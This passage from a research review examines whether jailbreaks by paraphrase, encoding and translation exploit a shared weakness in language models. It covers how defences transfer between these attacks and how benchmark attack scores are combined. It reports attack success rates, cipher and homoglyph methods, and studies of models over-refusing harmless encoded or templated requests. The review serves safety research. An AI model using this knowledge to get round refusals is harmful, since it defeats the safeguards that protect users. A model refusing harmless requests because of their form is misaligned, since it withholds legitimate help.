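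The researchers measured these three patterns but didn't restore the missing signal in each case to see whether the refusals came back. They did train the models to activate both signals together, which moved DAN and PAIR prompts close to ordinary harmful requests but left CodeAttack prompts among the harmless ones. This is consistent with a real difference between CodeAttack and the other two. But with only one attack of each type, the difference may be specific to CodeAttack and may not hold for obfuscation in general.

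The three attacks cover the three families of transform poorly. PAIR belongs with paraphrase, but its rewrites can add stories and reasons, so it is closer to persuasive rewriting than to plain rewording. CodeAttack obscures the request, as an encoding does, but it is not a cipher like base64 or ROT13. DAN is role-play, which fits none of the families, and no attack uses translation.

In Wang and colleagues' plots, successful translated requests had activations between those of harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that translation may be more like CodeAttack than DAN. But the researchers took these activations from the layer where they had found the refusal direction, and they point out that the model has to recognize harm before it triggers a refusal. The translated requests could have fallen in between because the model didn't recognize the harm, or because it recognized the harm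 but the refusal signal stayed weak.

### The weights behind harmful answers

For an attack to succeed, the model must write the harmful answer as well as not refuse. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this later step in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by *pruning*, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero. They pruned the weights that they estimated were important for harmful answers but not for harmless ones.

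Pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) was enough to sharply reduce harmful answers, and it left most other abilities largely intact. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Pruning weights chosen for one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other kinds, such as hate speech.

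The pruned models gave fewer harmful answers even when the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue, so their higher refusal rate does not fully explain the drop. They could still explain why a request was harmful, which suggests that knowing about harm and writing harmful text depend on partly different weights.

The same pruned models were tested on prompts encoded in base64 and prompts machine-translated into nine languages. The table shows average harmfulness before and after pruning, scored from 0 to 1 by a StrongREJECT judge. The translation column shows the average of the published figures for the nine languages.

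| Model | Plain English | Base64 | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 → 0.004 | Not tested | 0.091 → 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 → 0.011 | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.061 → 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 → 0.013 | 0.112 → 0.027 | 0.063 → 0.017 |

Orgad and colleagues left Llama out of the base64 test because it couldn't decode base64, and they dropped ROT13 because none of the three models could decode it. Including these cases would have produced low scores unrelated to pruning.

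On the two Qwen models, pruning reduced harmfulness by 88% and 76% under base64 and by about 81% and 73% under translation. This is limited evidence that encoding and translation share a mechanism, because the transforms hardly worked as attacks. Translation made Llama's responses more harmful than plain English did, but it made both Qwen models' responses less harmful. Base64 clearly increased harmfulness only on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so no model in the study was clearly more vulnerable to both transforms.

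The base64 scores also came from a minority of the 150 prompts. Before pruning, about 21% of the smaller Qwen model's responses and 18% of the larger one's scored above 0.3. After pruning, those shares fell to 2% and 3%.

When the researchers combined translation with an English role-play instruction, the unpruned models became much more vulnerable, and pruning cut harmfulness by over 99% in all three. This is a harder test of pruning, but much of the attack's strength came from the role-play. The study did not test paraphrase, since none of its eight attacks reworded the request.

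Even a strong result across all three attack families wouldn't show that the attacks exploit the same weakness. Orgad and colleagues say that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but aren't the whole mechanism. If writing a harmful answer requires certain weights, every successful attack will need them, however it got past refusal. This shared dependence wasn't inevitable, because a model could have used separate weights to answer encoded and translated requests.

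### Different routes to the same answer

The evidence is consistent with models processing different attacks differently in the early stages and similarly in later ones. Suppose Model P recognizes the harm in 90% of harmful requests in Swahili and 40% of those in base64, and Model Q does the reverse. Both models can read both forms, and both refuse 95% of the requests they recognize as harmful and none of the others. P then fails to refuse 14.5% of the Swahili requests (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) and 62% of the base64 ones, and Q's failure rates are the reverse.

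Adding the refusal direction could restore refusals in both models under both transforms, and pruning could stop the harmful answers. An experimenter would then find one mechanism for refusal and one for writing harmful text. But the Swahili and base64 scores would still rank P and Q in opposite orders, because the models differ in what they recognize as harmful. Internal evidence of a shared mechanism therefore can't replace comparing scores across models.

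A better test of a shared cause would use one model that can read all the transforms, and only requests that it refuses in plain English but answers once transformed. For each request, the experimenter would measure how much the transform weakened the harmfulness signal, then restore that signal to its plain-English level and check whether the model refuses again. A separate run would do the same with the refusal signal.

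If restoring the harmfulness signal brought back refusals for paraphrase, base64 and Swahili, all three would have worked by hiding the harm from the model. If restoring that signal worked for base64 but persuasive rewriting required restoring the refusal signal, the causes would differ. To support either conclusion, these changes would also have to leave the model giving useful answers to harmless requests in each form, and restore many more refusals than adding random vectors of the same size.

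None of these studies ran that experiment, but Qwen2.5-14B might suit part of it. Orgad and colleagues found that it could decode base64, and in Ivanova's tests it refused 95% of harmful requests in English but only 8% in Tajik. The experimenter would first have to check that the model understands the Tajik prompts. There would also be few base64 successes, since only about 30 of the 150 prompts produced a response that scored above 0.3.

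## Whether a defence against one transform protects against the others

If paraphrase, encoding and translation exploit the same vulnerability, a defence built against one should also protect against the others. Evidence on this is scarce. According to *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, most earlier work focuses on English and doesn't analyse how attacks perform against defences.

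### What a full experiment would look like

A developer would train several copies of one model, each on a different family of transforms, and test every copy on all the families.

| Trained on | Tested on rewording | Tested on encoding | Tested on translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English only | Control | Control | Control |
| Rewording | New rewordings | Transfer | Transfer |
| Encoding | Transfer | New ciphers | Transfer |
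| Translation | Transfer | Transfer | New languages |

The first row matters because any extra safety training may make a model more careful everywhere. Suppose a model fails to refuse 60% of harmful requests in Swahili. Training in Swahili lowers this to 10%, training in base64 lowers it to 35%, and the same amount of training in plain English lowers it to 50%. Measured from the plain English result, the base64 training achieves

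transfer = (50 − 35) / (50 − 10) = 0.375

of what direct training achieves. One shared weakness would put this number near 1 and separate weaknesses would put it near 0. The developer should also calculate it in the other direction, since training in Swahili might do nothing for base64.

Every cell also needs harmless requests in the same form. Here are four possible results in Swahili for the model trained on base64.

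| Result in Swahili | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% |
| Nothing transfers | 40% | 5% |
| Recognition of harm transfers | 90% | 5% |
| The model refuses anything that looks unusual | 90% | 85% |

The last two rows are identical for anyone who tests only harmful requests.

### Refusals that follow the form of a request

Real models do refuse text for looking unusual. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, each once in plain text and once in homoglyphs. Homoglyphs are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. The *harm gap* is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

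| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Homoglyphs: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 82 points | 99% / 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 81 points | 91% / 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 79 points | 93% / 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 37 points | 91% / 63% | 28 points |

The four models look about equally safe on harmful homoglyph requests. Llama refused 99% of them, but it refused harmless ones just as often, so its refusals are no evidence that it recognized any harm. Mistral seems to become much safer when the text is encoded, but most of that change also appears on harmless requests. A similar effect on harmless requests could explain why three models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

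Attack prompts usually tell the model that their text is encoded and ask it to work with that text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of these instructions separately by putting ordinary, readable requests inside them. With the instructions alone, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%, then to 33% when the text also used homoglyphs. So Llama reacts mostly to the instructions, and Qwen to the characters. Training each model to refuse this attack might therefore produce two different defences, and there is little reason to expect them to protect against the same other transforms.

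Models also respond differently to different encodings. Qwen refused 86% of harmful requests and only 9% of harmless ones when they were written in the bold mathematical alphabet from Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters. This separation was nearly as good as in plain text. Mistral could not decode this alphabet and refused every request in it, so a refusal doesn't show that the model decoded the request.

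*How I Aligned Your Model* reports a similar result for jailbreak templates placed around requests in many languages. Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of harmless requests without a template and 31.1% with one, while complying with fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of these refusals may be reasonable, but mislabelling wouldn't explain why the templates raised the refusal rate so much.

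Even in ordinary English, models can refuse a prompt because of its wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. If a model relies on such words to decide what to refuse, a paraphrase that avoids them may get past it, and training it to refuse more words would not help with a cipher or another language.

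Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that one can argue for refusing all homoglyph text, because few legitimate users send it. That argument doesn't work for Swahili, because refusing all Swahili text would stop the attacks but also shut out Swahili speakers.

### From a known attack to a new variant

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on repairs that generalize, tested whether a developer who sees one successful attack can quickly block others like it. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each observed attack, and the researchers used these to build five defences. The most effective was a fine-tuned filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the main model.

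The researchers used six kinds of attack, including ciphers, persuasive rewriting by another model, and conversations that gradually approach a harmful subject. They tested the defences on new requests using the same attacks and on unseen variants of those attacks. For ciphers, they gave the defences examples in the Caesar cipher and numeric character codes, then tested them on Morse code. With one example of each kind of attack, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the known attacks and by 93.6% on the new variants, averaged over three models.

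Every new variant came from one of the six kinds of attack that the filter had already seen, although this result is sometimes taken as evidence of protection against unseen attacks. In the matrix above, protection against Morse code in a model trained on encoding would not count as transfer to another family, because Morse code is only a new cipher. Some variants did borrow from other families. One added translated words and misspellings to the rewritten prompts, and another put the gradual conversations into leetspeak or base64. But the filter had also trained on ciphers and on attacks with translated words, so no family was wholly new to it.

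Peng and colleagues also checked that the filter did not block too many harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it refused no more of its training data than before. But the harmless prompts were ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which rarely contain Morse code, so a filter that blocked every message in Morse code would easily pass that check.

One printed example suggests that the filter may have learned to treat numeric codes as suspicious, whatever they spell. Peng and colleagues mention that the attack-writing model often failed to produce faithful examples, and they print one in numeric codes. It decodes to a muddled question about secure access to a network instead of the intended harmful request. A filter trained to block such an example learns to react to the encoding, because the text contains no harmful request to detect.

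A filter of this kind cannot list every cipher an attacker might invent, a limit that *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) raises. Even if each letter only stands for another letter, there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible alphabets. Protection against invented ciphers has to come either from treating unreadable text in general as suspicious or from understanding the request.

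### From ordinary safety training to encoded text

The Tülu 3 models allow a partial test of whether training a model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in plain text helps it do so in code, because their developers released a version after each of three training stages. The first stage trains the model to imitate good answers, the second trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the harm gap at all three stages.

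| After stage | Harm gap, plain text | Harmful / harmless refused, homoglyphs | Harm gap, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55 points | 99% / 79% | 20 points |
| Preference pairs | 79 points | 90% / 61% | 29 points |
| Checkable rewards | 80 points | 94% / 48% | 46 points |

The gap grew by 25 points in plain text and 26 in homoglyphs from the first stage to the last. The researchers conclude that the training improved both conditions but left the difference between them unchanged. Taken at face value, this would suggest a general ability to recognize harm, which carries over to encoded text, and a separate weakness to homoglyphs, which the training did not repair.

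The intermediate training stages fit that explanation less well. Preference training produced nearly all of the plain-text improvement but only about a third of the homoglyph improvement. Most of the remaining homoglyph improvement came in the final stage, when the plain-text gap hardly changed. Each of these changes is uncertain, with only 100 requests per cell. Still, because the gains came at different stages, they may have different causes, and their equal totals could be a coincidence. Testing a version trained without the final stage's mathematics, or with harmless homoglyph requests added, would help show whether the causes differ.

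Refusals of harmful homoglyph requests fell from 99% to 94%, so a test that used only harmful requests would have shown a slight decline instead of the improvement.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more direct way to extend safety training to unfamiliar forms. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) for helpfulness alone. It then generated examples in which the reasoning refers to written safety rules, removed the rules from the prompts, and trained the model on the edited examples. In the final stage, a second model with access to the rules scored the answers. The trained model has to recall the relevant rules and apply them to each request.

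In OpenAI's published example, the o1 model receives a request in ROT13, decodes it in its reasoning, checks it against the rules and refuses. If o1 generally works this way, the defence should extend to any cipher or language it can read, even if the safety training contained none of them. It is less clear whether the defence would extend to persuasive rewriting, where the model can already read the request and has to assess the reasons given with it.

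OpenAI reported strong generalization to situations unlike the training data. But its announcement gives no separate figures for encoded or non-English requests, and one successful refusal can't show how often the process works. OpenAI measured refusals of harmless requests with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, XSTest contains no encoded text, so it can't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests written in ROT13.

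In 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcing traits such as truthfulness in one subject area also improved a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas and made the model harder to steer toward harm with adversarial prompts. This is transfer between subjects, so it may not extend to paraphrase, encoding or translation. A model trained on finance could become more careful about medicine and still miss a harmful request in Zulu.

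*SoK*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, provides some outside evidence on deliberative alignment. They ran 13 attacks against ten models, and they list deliberative alignment among the safeguards of o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1. The table compares o1-mini with two other models under three of the attacks: CipherChat, the cipher attack by Yuan and colleagues; MultiJail, which translates requests; and PAP, which rewrites them persuasively.

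| Model | CipherChat | MultiJail | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.5% | 17.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5% | 68.5% | 62.5% |

The low success rates of all three attacks against o1-mini are consistent with a defence that covers every family. But the model also has other guardrails, and the study didn't test a version without deliberative alignment. The protection was also limited, since an attack that hides the request inside another task, such as completing a table or a piece of code, succeeded against o1-mini 68.5% of the time.

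Most of the ten models were less uniform across the attacks. The correlations across models, calculated from the published rates, are 0.16 between CipherChat and MultiJail, 0.23 between CipherChat and PAP, and 0.53 between MultiJail and PAP. With only ten models, all three 95% intervals include zero, and some models probably scored low on CipherChat because they failed to understand the cipher. If anything, o1-mini raises the correlations, because its rate is the lowest or nearly the lowest under each attack.

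### From some languages to others

There is better evidence about transfer between languages, because developers have long trained models mostly in English and hoped the result would carry over, but it does so only partly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 74.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran controlled training experiments with a new dataset in 12 European languages. Training only in English did not make models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm, but training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

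*How I Aligned Your Model* went further, with training data in up to 44 languages. It took harmful English requests, replaced the words that made them harmful with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. The harmful and harmless versions are nearly the same sentence, so a model trained on them can't use language or grammar to tell them apart. The table shows results for three models before and after training, tested on separate requests in up to 60 languages.

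| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

Llama and Apertus became much better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Olmo's success looks similar if one reads only the first column, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 17 points, almost as much as its harmful answers fell. Some of Olmo's improvement may therefore be general caution. (Training also had a cost for Llama, whose score on a school mathematics test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.)

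The models also improved in languages absent from the training data, by nearly as much as in the training languages. Together with the harmless controls, this is the best evidence here that a repair can help a model recognise harm in a new form. But the new form is another language, so the result shows that translation attacks in different languages share a weakness that training can fix. The main results for the trained models include no ciphers, so they don't show whether safety training in 44 languages would help with base64.

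Translating prompts may not be enough to make reasoning models safe in other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, an essay from an organization that runs AI safety courses, points out that these models learn to reason in the language of the prompt. If a developer trains safe reasoning only in English, the model has to reason safely in Swahili without having practised it. The essay presents this as an interpretation of its results, not a proof. If it is right, deliberative alignment could transfer better to ROT13, which o1 decoded into English in OpenAI's example, than to another language that the model reasons in.

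### Five defences against the same attacks

Xu, Hu and colleagues also added five existing defences to two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and measured how much each one reduced every attack. If α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it, then

defence success rate = (α − α_d) / α

A value of 100% means the defence stopped all the attacks that had worked. The first number in each cell is for Mistral and the second is for Llama.

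| Defence | What it does | CipherChat | MultiJail | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 55% / 100% | 78% / 95% | 1% / 94% |
| LlamaGuard | Screens prompts with a separate model | 90% / 22% | 87% / 72% | 33% / 36% |
| Hidden State Guard | Screens prompts by a model's activations | 100% / 100% | 20% / 49% | 100% / 100% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the answer | 57% / 0% | 34% / 51% | 2% / 33% |
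| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model | 60% / 100% | 86% / 78% | 68% / 96% |

Hidden State Guard shows the sharpest difference between attack families. It stopped every successful cipher and persuasion attack on both models, but at most half of the successful translation attacks. Across the full set of 13 attacks, it blocked at least 96% of successes for all except translation and an attack spread over several turns of conversation. *SoK* classes both ciphers and translation as exploits of specific flaws in a model, yet this defence blocks ciphers far more reliably than translation.

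How well a defence works depends as much on the model as on the attack. SelfReminder stopped 94% of the persuasion attacks that otherwise succeeded on Llama but almost none on Mistral, perhaps because the reminder relies on safety training, which is weaker in Mistral. A tester who tried this defence only on Llama would think that one short instruction protects against all three families of attack.

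These figures don't come from a transfer experiment, since nobody trained the defences on one family alone. Hidden State Guard may do badly on translation because its training examples were mostly in English, and adding a few hundred translated ones might fix this. Its perfect scores on ciphers and persuasion are also hard to interpret. Xu, Hu and colleagues found that successful prompts from different attacks form distinct clusters in a model's early layers, so a guard that reads activations could learn to recognize an attack's format rather than its harm.

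In tests of ordinary abilities, most of the defences had little effect on performance on mathematics and logic questions, but those questions don't look like attacks. Putting the same questions into a Caesar cipher, Swahili and PAP's persuasive wording would show whether Hidden State Guard lets harmless prompts through when they resemble attacks.

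## How to combine the scores

SORRY-Bench reports 160 attack success rates, one for each of eight models under each of 20 transforms, and most readers would prefer one number per model. Whether a single number makes sense depends on how the scores vary together and on what the number will be used for.

### What each answer allows

If a single factor explains the scores, a weighted average is a good summary and some of the tests are unnecessary. In the earlier one-factor example, plain rewording had a loading of 0.9, base64 0.8, a Caesar cipher 0.7 and Swahili 0.6. For scores rescaled to a variance of 1, the most accurate weights are proportional to

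loading / (1 − loading²)

so rewording gets 51% of the weight, base64 24%, Caesar 15% and Swahili 10%. The weighted average correlates with the factor at 0.94, a simple average at 0.92, and rewording alone at 0.90. A tester who only wanted to rank the models could use rewording and skip the other three.

A single factor also lets a tester use fewer requests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) tries this on six safety benchmarks, one of which has 5,694 items. For each benchmark, it fits a statistical model in which every item has a difficulty and a *discrimination*, which is how sharply the item separates safe language models from unsafe ones. It then either picks each new item based on the language model's earlier responses or gives every language model the same short list. In this kind of statistical model, an item's information is proportional to a² × p × (1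 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the chance of an unsafe response. If two requests discriminate equally well, one that the language model has a 50% chance of failing is about five times as informative as one it has a 5% chance of failing.

But a short list chosen this way favours requests that follow the single factor. It may leave out a request that is unusual only because the model complies with it in Swahili, so a tester who suspects several factors should choose a separate list for each family.

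If there are several factors, a benchmark should report a separate score for each group of transforms whose results agree. Here are the results for three models from SORRY-Bench under five forms of the same requests.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Gemma-7B | OpenChat-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 30% | 18% | 68% |
| French | 32% | 26% | 67% |
| Malayalam | 26% | 73% | 15% |
| Caesar cipher | 46% | 0% | 1% |
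| Logical appeal | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Average | 45% | 40% | 46% |

The averages are within six points of each other, but the models need different fixes. Gemma mostly refuses in English and mostly complies in Malayalam. OpenChat complies with most of the requests it can read, and its low scores in Malayalam and on the cipher probably come from misreading the requests.

A formative score, whose parts need not correlate at all, can also make sense as a total if it measures exposure to a defined threat. Timm and colleagues estimate that someone using their tools and random search would spend about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro to find one universal jailbreak in any of five dangerous areas. These estimates would mean the same thing whether or not biology scores correlated with cyber scores. A jailbreak that works in several areas counts only once because the attacker only has to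 find it once.

They give a lower limit on the cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found none. This is sensible, since a true rate of up to about 0.4% could still produce none in 1,000 random tries.

Even a well-defined total hides differences between areas. Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas. Timm and colleagues therefore also publish the results for each area.

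### How unreadable ciphers reverse a ranking

A benchmark that averages scores on plain and encoded requests can rank a model as safe because the model can't read the codes. The table shows how two models tested on SORRY-Bench score when plain English and the four encodings count equally.

| Model | Plain | ASCII | Caesar | Morse | Atbash | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 42% | 46% | 10% | 0% | 26% | 46% |
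| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 68% |

OpenChat complies with plain requests more than twice as often as GPT-4o, but it looks about twice as safe when the scores are averaged. GPT-4o has the fourth-lowest compliance rate of the eight models on plain requests and the highest on the average.

The judge that Xie and colleagues used counted nonsense responses as refusals, so the near-zero scores on the four unreadable ciphers pull OpenChat's average down. With nine such ciphers, the average would be about 7%, and a tester could push it as low as they liked by adding more.

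A model's inability to read a cipher shouldn't offset a bad score on plain requests, because it does nothing to protect against them. OpenChat's low cipher scores correctly reflect that sending it a request in Morse code doesn't work. But the average gives the success rate of an attacker who picks one of the five forms at random and sticks with it. An attacker who gets nonsense in reply to Morse code can ask again in plain English, and OpenChat then complies 68% of the time.

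The same average would also give a model a worse score for becoming more capable. If a later version of OpenChat could read ASCII codes and refused prompts written in them only as often as it refuses English ones, its average would rise from 14% to about 27%, although its tendency to refuse hadn't changed.

Averaging each model's scores over only the transforms it can read would fix this, but the averages would then cover different sets of tests. It's better to drop a transform from every model's average if any model can't read it, and to report the affected cells separately as unusable.

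### Mean, maximum and union coverage

The right way to combine the scores depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose Models J and K can both read requests that are reworded, encoded in base64 or translated into Swahili. Model J complies with 10% of the reworded requests, 10% of the base64 ones and 40% of the Swahili ones, while Model K complies with 20% of each.

| Summary | Attacker it describes | Model J | Model K |
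|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Picks one transform at random | 20% | 20% |
| Maximum | Knows which transform works best on this model and uses only that | 40% | 20% |
| Union coverage, if successes are independent | Tries all three on every request | 51.4% | 48.8% |

If the three transforms succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail against J is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486, so an attacker who tries all three has a 51.4% chance of success. For K, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the same attacker has a 48.8% chance. The two models are therefore equally safe against an attacker who picks one transform at random (20% for both), very different against one who uses the most effective transform (40% for J and 20% for K), and nearly the same against one who tries all three.

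The comparison between J and K depends on the independence assumption, under which J looks slightly worse. Without that assumption, union coverage could be as low as the highest single rate, if the most successful transform breaks every request that the others break. It could be as high as the sum of the rates, capped at 100%, if the transforms overlap as little as possible. The range is therefore 40% to 60% for J and 20% to 60% for K. K would be worse if its successes never overlapped and J's overlapped completely.

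SORRY-Bench's published averages for plain requests and the four encodings limit union coverage to 46% to 100% for GPT-4o and 68% to 69% for OpenChat. These ranges overlap, so the averages don't show which model has the higher coverage. A tester who keeps the outcome of each request can calculate union coverage directly. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend publishing every variant's rate along with the best, the mean and the union.

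The maximum and the union both rise as testers add transforms, even useless ones. Suppose ten transforms each have a true success rate of 20%, and a tester tries each on 100 requests. If the chance errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 26%. A tester can avoid this overestimate by finding the worst transform on half of the requests and measuring its rate on the other half.

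The union has to be compared with plain requests that get the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and drew 50 responses to each, using a setting that makes responses vary widely. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88% with about as many tries. The studies used different judges, but most of that 88% may have come from the number of tries.

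A weighted mean gives a model's overall rate for a known mixture of attacks. If a share w of the attacks is in Swahili and the rest are in the other two forms, J's rate is 10% + 30% × w, and K's is always 20%. J is safer if less than a third of attacks are in Swahili, and K is safer if more are. An equal-weight average gives Swahili a weight of one third, which is why the two models tie.

It's worth checking whether the weights change how the models rank before arguing about which weights to use. If one model has a lower rate than another under every transform, it will have a lower weighted mean whatever the weights. It will also have a lower maximum, but not necessarily a lower union.

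### When several tests measure the same thing

An average also depends on how many versions of each transform a benchmark includes. Suppose it has six ciphers, one rewording and one translation, and a model complies with 40% of requests under each cipher and 10% under each of the other two transforms. The average of the eight scores is 32.5%. Averaging within each family first, then across the three families, gives 20%. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns of the same effect in another field, where an average gives too much weight to abilities that the tests measure repeatedly.

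How much do the extra ciphers add? If n scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at r, their average has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of k unrelated scores has a variance of 1/k. Setting these equal gives the *effective number of tests*:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Six ciphers that correlate at 0.9 carry about as much information as 6 / 5.5, or 1.1, independent tests, yet they make up three quarters of the average. The extra five are still useful if the correlation comes from one weakness to ciphers, because the average of all six measures that weakness with a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.9 for a single cipher. However, they add no information about attacks translated into Swahili.

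Real correlations are rarely all equal. *BenchScope* (2026) allows for this by using the participation ratio, which is the square of the principal components' total variance divided by the sum of their squared variances. For the six ciphers, one component has a variance of 5.5 and five have 0.1, so the ratio is 36 / 30.3, or about 1.2. For the six tests on a leaderboard of open models, *BenchScope* found a ratio of 1.7. Two of those tests correlated at 0.96 across 4,576 models.

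Whether two tests are redundant can depend on the models being compared. In the same leaderboard data, scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test correlated at 0.50 across all the models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. A buyer choosing among a few similar models therefore can't assume that two tests are redundant just because their scores correlated across a much wider range of models.

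*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) shows how a tester might drop redundant tests. Its method starts with the benchmark that has the lowest average correlation with the others. It then repeatedly adds the benchmark whose highest correlation with those already chosen is lowest, and stops when every remaining benchmark correlates at 0.7 or more with at least one chosen benchmark. This reduced 54 benchmarks for AI agents to 12, including StrongREJECT.

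This method has two weaknesses for jailbreak scores. A correlation of 0.7 means that two rankings share only about half of their variance (0.7² = 0.49), so a test at the threshold may still add information. Also, a test whose scores are pure noise correlates with nothing, so the method would choose it early and could keep a cipher that no model can read. Testers should check reliability and comprehension before redundancy.

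### MLCommons' gap and grades

Maple and colleagues summarize each model in the MLCommons benchmark by a gap and two grades. The *Resilience Gap* is the fall in the rate of safe responses when attacks replace plain requests:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack

Across their eight models this is 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points.

The grades compare a model's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference model. The reference is the second safest on plain requests among the models with at most 31 billion parameters.

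| Grade | Rate of unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Each model gets one grade for plain requests and one under attack. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) used the same bands in an earlier version with 39 text models. Of these, 35 got a lower grade under attack than on plain requests, and six fell by two grades.

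The gap doesn't measure how safe a model was to begin with. In SORRY-Bench, translating requests into French lowers OpenChat's compliance by one percentage point and raises GPT-4o's by two, so OpenChat has the better gap. But OpenChat still complies with 67% of the French requests, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. Maple and colleagues treat safety on plain requests and resistance to attack as separate properties, so readers need the underlying scores as well as the gap.

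A gap near zero can also hide large changes in both directions. If an attack makes a model answer 20 requests it had refused and misread 20 it had answered, the gap is zero. Goel and colleagues suggest counting the two kinds of change separately.

Judge errors can produce a measured gap between plain requests and attacks even when the model complies with both equally often. Suppose it complies with 5% of each, and the judge detects the same share of those successes in both. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses to plain requests and 10% of safe responses to attacks, the measured gap is 0.08 × 0.95, or 7.6 points. The published average gap is the same size, but nobody has measured the judge's false alarms separately for plain requests and attacks.

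Comparing each model with a reference model partly protects the grades from judge errors, since Maple and colleagues expect errors that all models share to cancel out. This works if the judge only misses successes, and misses the same fraction for every model, because that fraction cancels in the ratio, but false alarms don't cancel. In this hypothetical example, the judge detects 83.6% of real successes and wrongly flags 15% of safe responses from every model.

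| Model | True rate | True ratio and grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very safe | 1% | 0.1, Very Good | 15.7% | 0.72, Good |
| Reference | 10% | 1, Good | 21.9% | 1, Good |
| Unsafe | 40% | 4, Poor | 42.4% | 1.94, Fair |

False alarms pull every ratio toward 1, so the grades bunch together in the middle.

Relative grades also change when the reference does. A model with an unsafe rate of 8% is Good if the reference has 10%, and Poor if a later reference has 2%. The gap is similarly hard to compare across versions of the benchmark. It was 19.8 points in 2025 and 7.57 in 2026, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

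The choice of attacks also affects the overall score, and Goel and colleagues concluded that it was critical to their result. They gave every attack equal weight and found that the weak attacks diluted the effect of the strong ones. For example, two attacks that each succeed 50% of the time average 50%, but adding eight that succeed 5% of the time lowers the average to 14%. In their tests, all but one of the attacks lowered at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points, and all but one made at least one model safer than it was on plain requests.

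Averages by model and by attack category don't show which attacks each model is vulnerable to. Two models can have the same average even if one is vulnerable only to encoding and the other only to translation.

### One headline number or a profile

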